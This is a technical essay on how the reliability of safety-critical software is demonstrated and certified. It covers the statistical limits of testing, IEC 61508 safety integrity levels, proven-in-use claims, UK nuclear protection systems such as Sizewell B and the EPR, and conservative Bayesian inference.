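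Littlewood and Strigini started from the premise that software should have numerical requirements when engineers treat the other risks in a system numerically. They did not consider the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour absurd, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about one chance in ten of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They argued that if a risk analysis of the whole aircraft produces that limit, the limit has to cover design errors too, because a mistake in the code can kill passengers just as a broken part can.

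They then asked whether a good development process could supply the confidence that testing cannot. Suppose that a method has produced n systems and that every one met its reliability target. For an observer who began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next system also meets its target is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, the formula gives an 11/12 probability that the next system will reach its target, leaving one chance in twelve that it falls short. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row. The formula treats all the projects as alike and assumes we know that each earlier system reached its target, which for 10⁻⁹ would take an enormous amount of service. An observer may reasonably start with more confidence in a careful method than the formula allows, but then has to say where that confidence came from. Combining a good process with a long failure-free test gives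 more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judged the gain far too small to reach the highest targets.

This led them to criticise the aviation guidance. In their reading of DO-178A and a draft of DO-178B, the authorities demanded a very low failure probability, conceded that nobody could prove it, and accepted other, insufficient evidence instead. The criticism is fair if the authorities treat a completed list of objectives as proof of a 10⁻⁹ failure probability. It is weaker against the text of DO-178, which does not assign software a failure rate. Yet the gap remains for the aircraft as a whole, because the term s in the elevator example still has to be small.

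Littlewood and Strigini preferred to add separate safety mechanisms to the surrounding system so that it does not need an extremely reliable program. British nuclear regulators already worked this way and limited how reliable an assessor could assume software to be. Where no such design is possible, the developers should say what reliability they can support, so that the people responsible can decide openly whether to accept the risk.

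In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still held to their main conclusion but complained about how others had used it. Some people had cited arguments like theirs to defend DO-178B, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ statistically, then certifying software without such a demonstration must be correct. That does not follow, because the impossibility of one kind of evidence does not make another kind sufficient. The impossibility does mean that a regulator who insisted on a statistical demonstration could not certify the aircraft. A regulator may have good reasons to certify it anyway, and the decision should then rest on those reasons.

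They also corrected a second misreading. Many writers credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone can claim for software, typically a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They had set no such limit and thought a single limit for every system, from a few lines of code in a reactor to air traffic control, would be absurd. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

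The main point Littlewood and Strigini reconsidered was what good development practice is evidence for. Because reviews, proofs and coverage tests help engineers avoid and remove faults, the two regarded them as evidence that a program may contain no faults at all. This evidence does little to show whether a program that does contain faults fails once in 10⁵ hours or once in 10⁹.

If a fleet will fly 10⁸ hours, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives it roughly a 10% chance of ever suffering the failure. An assessor who is 90% sure that the program has no fault capable of causing the failure can also put the chance at no more than 10%, without claiming any failure rate. Ninety per cent is a much more ordinary figure than 10⁻⁹, and later work on conservative Bayesian inference combines beliefs of this sort with test results. But the assessor still has to justify the 90%, and Littlewood and Strigini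 complained that nobody collects evidence of how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

### The dispute over statistical models

Daniels and Tudor agree that tests cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁹, but they also call the usual statistical model of software failure fundamentally flawed. That model is the *Bernoulli process*, a series of trials that all have the same chance of failure and in which earlier trials do not affect later ones. Their examples of an overflowing counter and a mishandled leap day do not fit this model. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software had worked on Ariane 4 but failed under a different flight profile. They make an exception for a simple interlock that keeps no record of earlier runs.

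Two replies appeared in the same journal later in 2022. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) distinguish between misusing a model and the model being invalid. They consider it a textbook mistake to test a program whose behaviour depends on the date without sampling all the dates on which people will use it. They think the Bernoulli model suits a reactor protection system well because a year may pass between demands. For software that carries information from one run to the next, statisticians have more general models.

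*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) sets out what testers must do before they use the Bernoulli model. They must define a trial with a known starting state, an input and a clear outcome, and they must prevent one trial from affecting the next, usually by resetting the memory. The counter example violates these rules, so testers who followed them would not have applied the model to it.

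The replies rebut the claim that the model is flawed in general, but they also show that it is safe to use only in a narrow range of cases. Resetting a flight control computer after every input would make the test unlike any real flight, so testers would have to treat a whole flight as one trial.

Ladkin himself gives an example of a harder problem. When experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals in an area of the North Sea and took a ship through it, the ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer believed the radar did not use those signals, but one small component took its timing from them. Testers cannot include an input in their sample if they do not know it exists. Mistakes of this kind usually make a program look more reliable than it is, so Daniels and Tudor's examples, if anything, strengthen the 1993 argument.

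They propose proving mathematically that software meets its requirements, with testing where needed. In support, they describe a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick in which organisers planted 48 errors in automotive software designs. Human reviewers and two software tools all found the 48. A proof tool from Tudor's company worked 60–80% faster and found a 49th error that nobody had planted. The trial is decent evidence that proof saves time, but it did not measure how often the finished software would fail.

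As Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Daniels and Tudor largely concede this when they call requirements the weak link in aviation software.

Daniels and Tudor also rely on nearly 30 years of safe service under DO-178B and its successor. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is impressive, but reply that an argument from it is itself statistical. To apply it to a new aircraft, someone would have to show that earlier systems met the target and that they did so because their developers followed the guidance. Daniels and Tudor cannot consistently reject statistical inference from operation and also depend on it to support the process they favour.

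### Where software can be measured

Plenty of software has a target that testing can reach. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, makes the case from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. He begins with the harm done by leaving a number out. In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third component can cause the system to fail by itself. The mechanical part has a failure probability of 10⁻² and the third component 10⁻⁵. Analysts often give software a token value such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the third component look like the only one worth improving. If the evidence supports no better than 10⁻² for the program, the backed-up pair fails with probability

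10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴,

ten times the figure for the third component. The engineers would have spent their money in the wrong place. Ashmore does not need a precise value for this argument, since an estimate within a factor of ten is enough to change the decision.

He then shows that some programs are small enough for testing to measure their failure probability. About 4.6 million failure-free tests support a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand with 99% confidence. His team's automated test system ran and checked 320 cases a second on each processor core, comparing every answer with a formal specification. At that speed, a 32-core machine would finish the 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes.

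The same machine could test every possible input of a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. There are 2²⁷, or about 134 million, combinations, and running them all would take less than four hours. If the program keeps no memory of earlier inputs and the test setup is sound, the testers have seen every case and have nothing left to estimate.

Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as the input grows. Adding a fourth 8-bit number would multiply the testing time by 256, to about 39 days, and adding a fifth would increase it to 27 years. For real-time software, the requirement is per hour, so Ashmore's 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours of testing, which he thinks is barely plausible. For a monitor that has to act only in rare conditions, he suggests testing just the inputs that should trigger it, although the engineers must then deal with false alarms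 separately.

Ashmore's results are consistent with those of Butler and Finelli, who called failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour "moderate" and claimed only that lower rates were infeasible to measure by testing. He objects to the habit of applying that claim to all critical software. He expects that standards will never require such measurements, because they do not suit every program, and he warns that engineers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

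## Industrial safety systems: IEC 61508

Many industrial safety systems resemble the simple monitors that Ashmore had in mind. For example, a computer might monitor the temperature of a chemical reactor for years before it has to open a valve within seconds. IEC 61508 is the general standard for such systems, and committees in particular industries base their own standards on it. Unlike DO-178, it ties each level to a range of failure probabilities, but developers still justify their software mainly by the methods they used to write it.

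Britain's Health and Safety Executive published guidance on programmable electronic systems in the 1980s. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, then published IEC 61508 in parts between 1998 and 2000, with the original software requirements appearing in 1998 (IEC, 2010). The second edition appeared in 2010 and is still current in October 2026. Its replacement is close to approval. The vote on the first part is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new scope will include some forms of artificial intelligence, subject to extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440.

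### The four levels

A safety function is an action that keeps a plant safe or makes it safe again, such as cooling a reactor that overheats. Each one gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. In low demand mode, the function has to act no more than once a year, and its target is a pfd. If it acts more often or works continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands:

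| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns agree for a function that has to act about once a year. With a pfd of 10⁻³, it would fail about once in a thousand years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. This puts it close to the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in both columns.

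Aviation uses the strictest figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, as an upper limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) sets the same figure as the lowest target that engineers may choose for a single system. IEC considers it the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve, although simple ones may do better.

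Only dangerous failures count towards the hourly target, so a safety function can fail without the failure being counted, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. If a sensor briefly reports a false spike in temperature and the software does not open the valve, the safety function has failed. But nothing was overheating, so under the IEC's definition the failure does not count against the software's safety integrity. An operator who logged only dangerous failures would miss this evidence of a fault.

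### From a hazard to a level

A hypothetical chemical reactor overheats about once in ten years, and its vessel would burst if nothing intervened. The owners will accept one burst in 20,000 years. A mechanical relief valve prevents nine bursts in ten, which leaves one dangerous overheating per century for an electronic cooling function to deal with. The highest acceptable pfd for that function is

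(1 / 20,000) ÷ (1 / 100) = 5 × 10⁻³,

so it needs SIL 2. Without the relief valve, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the function would need SIL 3. Aviation's levels depend mainly on how bad a failure could be. In IEC 61508, how often the danger arises and what else protects against it matter too.

Engineers next calculate the contribution of random hardware failures. Suppose that a part develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour and that technicians test it every T hours. The chance that it has already failed is zero just after a test and about λT just before the next one, so its average pfd is about λT/2. Let the rates be 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the temperature sensor, 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the controller and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the cooling valve. A fault in any of them defeats the function, so the rates add up to 9.2 × 10⁻⁷. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours, the pfd is

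9.2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.0 × 10⁻³.

The hardware is reliable enough for this reactor. If the technicians tested it only every two years, its average probability of failure on demand would double to 8.1 × 10⁻³, which is still in the SIL 2 band but higher than this reactor allows.

The calculation contains no term for the program in the controller. The limit leaves room for a program with a probability of failure on demand of about 10⁻³, and about 3,100 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. IEC 61508 does not require developers to show that the program achieves it. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software inherits a reliability requirement from the function it serves and that demonstrating it should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

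### Recommended techniques

Software takes the SIL of the safety function it performs. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the level applies to the smallest unit that the developers can show to be separate from the rest of the program. If they cannot show that the cooling function is separate from the code that draws the operator's screen, the screen code must also meet SIL 2.

The software part of the standard contains tables that grade techniques by SIL. These three rows come from the 2010 edition:

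| Technique | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that take every branch in the code | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| Probabilistic testing during final validation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

Formal proof that a program meets its specification follows the same pattern as the previous two techniques. Developers who omit a highly recommended technique must justify the omission and get the assessor's agreement. DO-178C leaves less room for negotiation but more freedom in how developers meet its objectives.

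Probabilistic testing means running the program on inputs drawn from its operational profile and estimating how often it fails. The tables recommend it most strongly at SIL 4, where it is least practical for a controller in continuous mode. Showing at 95% confidence that the controller meets even the lenient end of SIL 4 takes 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or 34,000 years. The testing is feasible in low demand mode, which covers systems such as a reactor's emergency cooling. The lenient end then takes 30,000 failure-free demands, which a simulator running one a minute would finish in three weeks.

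### What a SIL entitles developers to claim

In the introduction to the draft third edition, IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it still permits developers who have met all the requirements to claim that the safety function achieves its target figure. This is a convention for safety reports that gives assessors a point at which to stop asking for more, but no measurement supports it. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that the people who depend on IEC 61508 still did not agree on what can be claimed about the dependability of a system built to a given SIL.

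Between SIL 2 and SIL 4, the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of a hundred, but the only change for the software is how strongly the technique tables recommend certain techniques. The tables therefore give no basis for assuming, as some readers do, that "SIL 3 software" fails at a rate within the SIL 3 band.

Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and product quality. He was thinking of management schemes such as the Capability Maturity Model, so the remark applies less directly to tables of technical methods. He was more positive about mathematical methods, citing the British company Praxis, which found 0.22 defects per thousand lines in a 27,000-line helicopter landing system (about six defects) and 0.04 per thousand in a 100,000-line smart card project (about four).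 These results were impressive at a time when good practice left somewhat under one defect per thousand lines, but they do not measure how often the software fails.

A more cautious interpretation is that a higher SIL gives more confidence that the program contains no dangerous fault. IEC uses the term *systematic capability* for a similar idea: confidence, graded from SC 1 to SC 4, that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults for use in a function of the corresponding SIL. IEC (2026) lists a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that its components achieve among the changes to the software part of the third edition. The draft also contains a note that applying the standard to one part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL. Strictly speaking, an operating system or program library therefore has no SIL of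 its own.

DO-178C attaches no failure rate to its levels, so this dispute does not arise there. IEC 61508 does attach one, which gives assessors a figure to compare with a program's record in service.

### Annex D: judging software by its record

Annex D of Part 7 offers guidance on doing this for software that already exists. Such software may never have gone through the recommended development process, and Ladkin knows of process control software in wide use in Europe that did not. The annex is not binding. It applies the formula for a failure-free test to each SIL:

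| SIL | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |

Daniels and Tudor's version gives 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. This must be an error, because higher confidence requires more evidence and the figure for 95% is already 3 × 10⁶ hours. The correct value is −ln(0.01) / 10⁻⁶, or about 4.6 × 10⁶ hours.

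The annex calculates from the strict end of each band. A program with 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours qualifies for SIL 3, although the same record supports a rate below 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence, which is in the SIL 4 band. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate from the lenient end in their own tables, so they require a tenth of the hours. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on the same problem, also uses the lenient end and requires nearly 500,000 hours for the lowest reliability level with 99% confidence. Two assessors who agree on the facts of a record could therefore reach different verdicts.

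The chapter describes Annex D as "not very useful", because few real programs meet the conditions for using it. IEC has since revised the annex for the third edition, with new wording, explanations and examples (IEC, 2026). The software part will also incorporate a separate 2016 specification on existing software and extend it to components that need SC 3 or SC 4.

### An operating system "proven in use"

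Assessors told Ladkin that many developers would like to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and get a SIL. He and Littlewood examine a typical case. A client wants to run SIL 3 software on a real-time operating system, one designed to respond within fixed time limits, and has detailed logs of about 10⁸ hours in which a particular continuous function never failed. Ten thousand machines would accumulate those hours in about 14 months. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is inside the SIL 3 band, but 10⁸ hours is only a third of the operating time Annex D asks for.

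Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim anyway. An operating system's state depends on what has happened since it started, so a single trial has to be a whole run from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything the system received during that run, including the order and timing. Hardly any such sequence will have occurred twice. They infer that exactly the same sequences would have to recur in the new installation, and they cannot see how anyone would show that this will happen.

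This demands too much, because a random sample can support predictions about inputs that are not in it, and the formula for a failure-free test relies on that. The client does have to show that the old and new inputs follow the same distribution, which is already hard. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a program that stops performing its critical function when a certain combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The old users never entered that combination. If the equipment in the new plant occasionally produces it, the program will fail there despite its failure-free record.

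How closely the distributions must match depends on the target. If a fraction d of the demands in the new plant are of a kind the old record does not cover, the pfd can rise by at most d. A SIL 1 function that may fail on one demand in ten can tolerate a mismatch of 1%. For a continuous SIL 3 function, a single unfamiliar input that causes a failure once in a thousand years is enough to exceed the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that level, Ladkin and Littlewood are right in practice to insist on "identical" rather than "similar" distributions.

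According to one story, the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator. When someone changed the code to clear that memory, the generator reportedly stopped working properly. Data left from one run can therefore affect the next, which violates the assumption that trials are independent. Treating the seed as another input would help only if engineers knew the distribution of its values.

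Taken together, Ladkin and Littlewood's paper and the book chapter require the following of a proven-in-use claim:

- The software is the same version throughout, and its output depends only on its input.
- Each run starts from a known state, or the engineers recognise and exclude every run that does not.
- The chance of failure stays constant over time.
- Somebody has detected and recorded every failure, including any that another fault concealed.
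- The new use has the same distribution of inputs and the same surroundings as the old one.
- No unnoticed outside influence affects the software.

Complete failure records may be the hardest of these to guarantee for ordinary commercial software, because a user who restarts a frozen computer seldom reports the freeze, and the restart removes most of the evidence.

Small protection functions are more likely to meet the condition that output depends only on input, even if they need some memory. A controller that cools a reactor when its temperature rises too fast must store earlier readings. Ladkin and Littlewood divide such a program into a first stage that turns the readings into a rate of rise and a second stage that acts when the rate passes a limit. The second stage stores nothing, so it meets the condition. Engineers can also treat all the readings between one reset and the next as a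 single input, provided the reset clears the memory. Some nuclear protection systems already work this way, taking in readings for a short time, acting if necessary, and returning to their initial state before the next demand.

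## Nuclear protection systems: software that kept a number

A reactor protection system reads measurements such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down when they pass set limits. Months or years may pass between demands. When British designers used a computer for this at the end of the 1980s, the nuclear regulator continued to ask how likely the system, including its software, was to fail. It still does, and it limits how low a probability designers may claim.

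### Sizewell B

In 1989 the MP Malcolm Bruce asked the government about the safety of relying solely on computers to protect two planned reactors, Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C. The minister replied that each would have a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system without computers (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1989). Littlewood reports that the primary system at Sizewell B ran about 100,000 lines of code and that the secondary was hard-wired and much simpler.

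Protection as a whole had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the typical split between the primary and secondary systems as

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The computer had the wider job but a weaker reliability claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that the software-based system originally had to meet a stricter target of 10⁻⁴. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectors wanted excellent production, independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing before they would let it operate. Littlewood describes the static analysis, in which engineers examine the code without running it, as the largest exercise of its type ever attempted,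 but some of the more complex code could not be analysed this way. The tests were intensive but were not statistically representative of real demands.

The experts could not agree that this evidence justified 10⁻⁴ with enough confidence. Engineers then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 10⁻³ would be sufficient, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the secondary system. The regulators accepted the revised figure.

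In the elevator example from aviation, the analyst had no value for s, the rate at which shared software disables both computers. The Sizewell analysts did assign figures to *common mode failures*, in which one cause disables several parts together. In *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, Daly and Orme (1992) report that these figures, not the random failure rates, limited what the analysts could claim.

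Some of the reasoning about the software was loose, however. According to Bishop and colleagues, it seemed at one stage to run roughly as follows: we are reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, so we will claim only 10⁻³ and treat that as certain. They worked out when such a step is valid. If an assessor has a doubt x that the pfd is worse than y, the chance of failure on the next demand is, in the worst case,

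x + y − xy.

If y is 10⁻⁴, the result stays within 10⁻³ only if x is at most about 0.0009. The assessor would have to be 99.91% sure of the stronger claim, which is much more than "reasonably confident". Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident the Sizewell assessors had been.

After regulators licensed the reactor, engineers tested the software on statistically representative demands. Littlewood's account implies about 46,000 demands without a failure, enough to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand with 99% confidence. Bishop and colleagues, including Littlewood, later wrote that the tests supported 10⁻³ with high confidence. The more modest figure is safer to rely on, and it is the one the plant's safety case needed.

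### The UK EPR

For the next British design, a version of the EPR pressurised water reactor, the French companies EDF and Areva initially claimed a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for the main protection system and 10⁻⁴ for its backup, both of which were computer systems. Multiplied together, the claims give 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than the requirement at Sizewell B. (Aviation's 10⁻⁹ is per hour, so the two figures aren't equivalent. With one demand a year, a pfd of 10⁻⁹ would mean one failure in a billion years.) In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that requirements had become stricter without matching progress in the ability to validate systems against them.

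The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, objected in a formal regulatory issue that World Construction Network dates to 16 April 2009. It thought the two figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate" and pointed out that 10⁻⁵ went beyond its normal limit of 10⁻⁴ for such a system. HSE recorded in its next assessment that the companies had agreed to lower their claims for the computers. The companies also added a third system that used no computers.

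ONR's *Issues Arising from RI02* lists the new claims as 10⁻⁴ for the protection system, 10⁻² for the computer-based backup and 10⁻³ for the non-computerised system. Their product is still 10⁻⁹, but the two computer-based systems now contribute only 10⁻⁶, and the simpler, non-computerised system has to provide the remaining 10⁻³.

ONR required the companies to justify each of the three figures and to show that the systems were diverse and independent enough to multiply the figures. ONR also asked about components that more than one system used, such as sensors. If a shared sensor failed on one demand in a million, for example, the combined probability of failure could not be below 10⁻⁶, however good the three systems were.

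ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) concluded this part of the design review. EDF is now building the reactor at Hinkley Point C. An inspector judged that the arrangements there for functional testing of the protection system were appropriate (ONR, 2024).

### What the regulator accepts now

ONR's current guide dates from December 2023 and is due for review in December 2026. It treats 10⁻⁴ as the best pfd that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system, although it leaves room for a lower figure if software engineering improves. At the other end, an operator who wants to claim a pfd much below 0.3 must justify it. Between these limits, the acceptable claim depends on the system's safety class and on the IEC 61508 techniques that its developers used:

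| Safety class | Techniques initially expected | Claim initially acceptable (pfd) | Best claim with further evidence (pfd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

ONR gives less credit for these techniques than IEC 61508 does. The standard's SIL 4 band runs from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁵, but ONR accepts claims only down to 10⁻⁴.

An operator has to argue the case in two ways. *Production excellence* covers the developers' own work, from the specification to the finished system. *Independent confidence-building* is a separate examination of the final product by people outside the supplier's organisation, preferably with different methods. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat as many of the independent checks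 as necessary.

These numerical claims are closer to assurance levels than they appear. ONR tells inspectors to rely primarily on non-statistical evidence, and it cites a nuclear standard, IEC 61513, under which software reliability is "usually a qualitative measure". A claim of 10⁻² for a class 2 system may therefore be mostly a judgement about how well the developers worked. But unlike a letter grade, the number can be contradicted by a test, and it goes into the calculation for the whole plant, which may show that the design needs another safety system.

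When a function needs better than 10⁻⁴, ONR expects a simple hardware system as a backup and accepts a second computer only as a special case. According to the guide, whether two complex computer-based systems fail independently "remains an open question despite significant research". To keep designers from accumulating credit from many weak systems, the guide also limits the combined claim for all low-integrity systems that act in one sequence of events to no better than about 10⁻¹.

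### Statistical testing

To support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure. Real demands are too rare to provide that many, but testers can simulate demands one after another. If each test takes ten minutes, ten rigs would finish in about a month, but supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take billions of hours of testing.

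The task's simplicity also helps. Engineers can largely state the task as a set of limits and required responses, so they can work out the right answer to each test. The program may still be complex, as the 100,000 lines at Sizewell B show.

The engineers start from the final version of the software, in the configuration the plant will use. For the UK EPR, ONR expected statistical testing to begin after the factory acceptance tests, the last check before the equipment leaves for the site.

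Next they describe the operational profile, which covers the plant faults that could require a shutdown, how often each occurs, and how temperatures, pressures and flows would change during it. They draw demands at random in proportion to those frequencies, and a model of the plant turns each one into a stream of sensor readings. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) warn in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* that these readings must follow the distribution expected in operation, as well as being possible in the plant.

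A wrong profile can hide a serious fault. Suppose that one kind of event makes up 10% of real demands and the software mishandles one such event in 500. This fault alone gives a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit. With the right profile, 46,000 tests would include about nine failures, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 10,000. If the testers used that kind of event in only 1% of the tests, they would expect about one failure and have a 40% chance of seeing none.

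A *test harness* then feeds the readings to the protection system and records its response. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a harness that Rolls-Royce and Associates developed to test Sizewell B equipment. The protection system must return to the same state before each test.

More tests may not help an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under some beliefs about how the tests are correlated, a cautious assessor should eventually lose confidence as the failure-free run grows. This is because a program slightly worse than the limit could also pass a very long run of tests if they are strongly correlated.

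Finally, someone or something, which engineers call an *oracle*, has to judge each output. ONR warns that creating one can be difficult. If the oracle overlooks half of all failures at random, 46,000 apparent successes support a failure probability no lower than 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the oracle and the program are based on the same misunderstanding, the oracle will pass the same wrong answer every time, and extra tests will not reveal the mistake.

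Even when the system passes every test, the claim that the tests support depends on the chosen confidence level. ONR asks for high confidence, such as 99%, when the tests help justify the equipment, but accepts 50% for a best estimate in the model of the plant's overall risk. At 50%, about 7,000 tests are enough to support the same claim of 10⁻⁴.

Engineers can test a neural network the same way, but the profile and the oracle are harder to get right for a component that interprets the outside world. Nuclear engineers can list the events that should trigger a shutdown, but a car's camera will encounter scenes that nobody listed, and someone must decide what each image contains.

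### Two channels, one possibly perfect

Testing of this kind stops near 10⁻⁴, well short of the 10⁻⁷ that Sizewell B needed. Littlewood and John Rushby of the research institute SRI found a way to justify a smaller figure for a system of two channels, either of which can carry out the safety function. Channel A is complex and will fail sometimes. Channel B performs only the essential function and is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Their result, which Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, summarise, is

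pfd of the system ≤ pfd of A × pnp of B,

where pnp is the probability that B is not perfect.

The derivation is short. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails on every demand that defeats A. The system's pfd is then at most the chance that B is imperfect multiplied by the chance that A fails on a demand. In Littlewood's example, A has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and B has a 10⁻² probability of being imperfect, so the system achieves at least

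10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶.

Demonstrating 10⁻⁶ directly would take 4.6 million failure-free tests. Multiplying the other channel's pfd by a pfd of 10⁻² for B would not justify the same claim, because the two channels may fail on the same demands. But whether B contains a fault is fixed when its developers finish it and does not depend on later demands, so the probability that it contains one can be multiplied by the other channel's pfd.

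This holds if the assessor knows both values. In practice the assessor has to estimate them, and the doubts about the two estimates may be linked. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the engineers misunderstood the plant, and that if they did, B certainly contains a fault and A fails on one demand in a hundred. That possibility alone contributes 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ to the bound, a hundred times the figure in Littlewood's example. Burns and Littlewood argue that the doubts are independent in one special case, which is missed deadlines in real-time software. There, engineers measure how long A's tasks take and use mathematical analysis to work out how long B's take.

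A learned component could serve as channel A, which needs only a measured reliability. Channel B needs a credible chance of perfection, which is difficult to achieve in self-driving cars and similar systems. A reactor's secondary system can measure pressure or temperature directly, but a backup that must recognise a pedestrian needs its own perception, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such guards are hard to build without machine learning. If both channels contain neural networks, neither is plausibly perfect.

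### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can also combine the belief that a single program may be free of faults with the results of testing that program. Bayesian methods normally require a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which few experts can supply. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor gives only the beliefs they are willing to state, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs.

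Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb. If the development process makes the assessor 95% confident that the program has no faults, then after n hours without a failure the program is likely to run for another 10n hours without one. So 10⁴ hours of testing would support a claim about the next 10⁵ hours, which might cover the first year of a small fleet. Experience in service could later extend the claim.

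The arithmetic shows where the factor of ten comes from and how much depends on the 95%. Suppose that the program, if it has faults, fails on average once in 4n hours. Such a program passes the test with probability e^(−1/4), or 0.78. After the test, the chance that the program is faulty has fallen from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.78) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.78) ≈ 3.9%.

A faulty program of this kind has a 92% chance of failing in the next 10n hours, so the overall chance of a failure in that time is about 3.6%. This is close to the worst case, because a program that failed more often would probably not have passed the test, and one that failed less often would be more likely to survive the next 10n hours. The chance of another 10n hours without a failure is therefore at least 96%, whatever the failure rate. For Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance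 is only about 9%.

Nearly all of the 96% comes from the prior belief, because before any testing the assessor could already claim a 95% chance that the program would survive for any length of time. The test is more useful over shorter periods. For the next n hours, it cuts the worst-case chance of a failure from 5% to 1.3%. If the assessor starts only 50% sure that the program is free of faults, the worst-case chance of surviving another 10n hours falls to about 60%. At 5% prior confidence, it is again about 9%.

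A single failure can invalidate the argument. It proves that the program has at least one fault, and because the assessor has not said how often a faulty program fails, the most pessimistic assumption is that it will fail again at once. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the assessor can avoid this problem by also stating how confident they are that the failure probability lies in each of several ranges. They then need grounds for each of those statements too.

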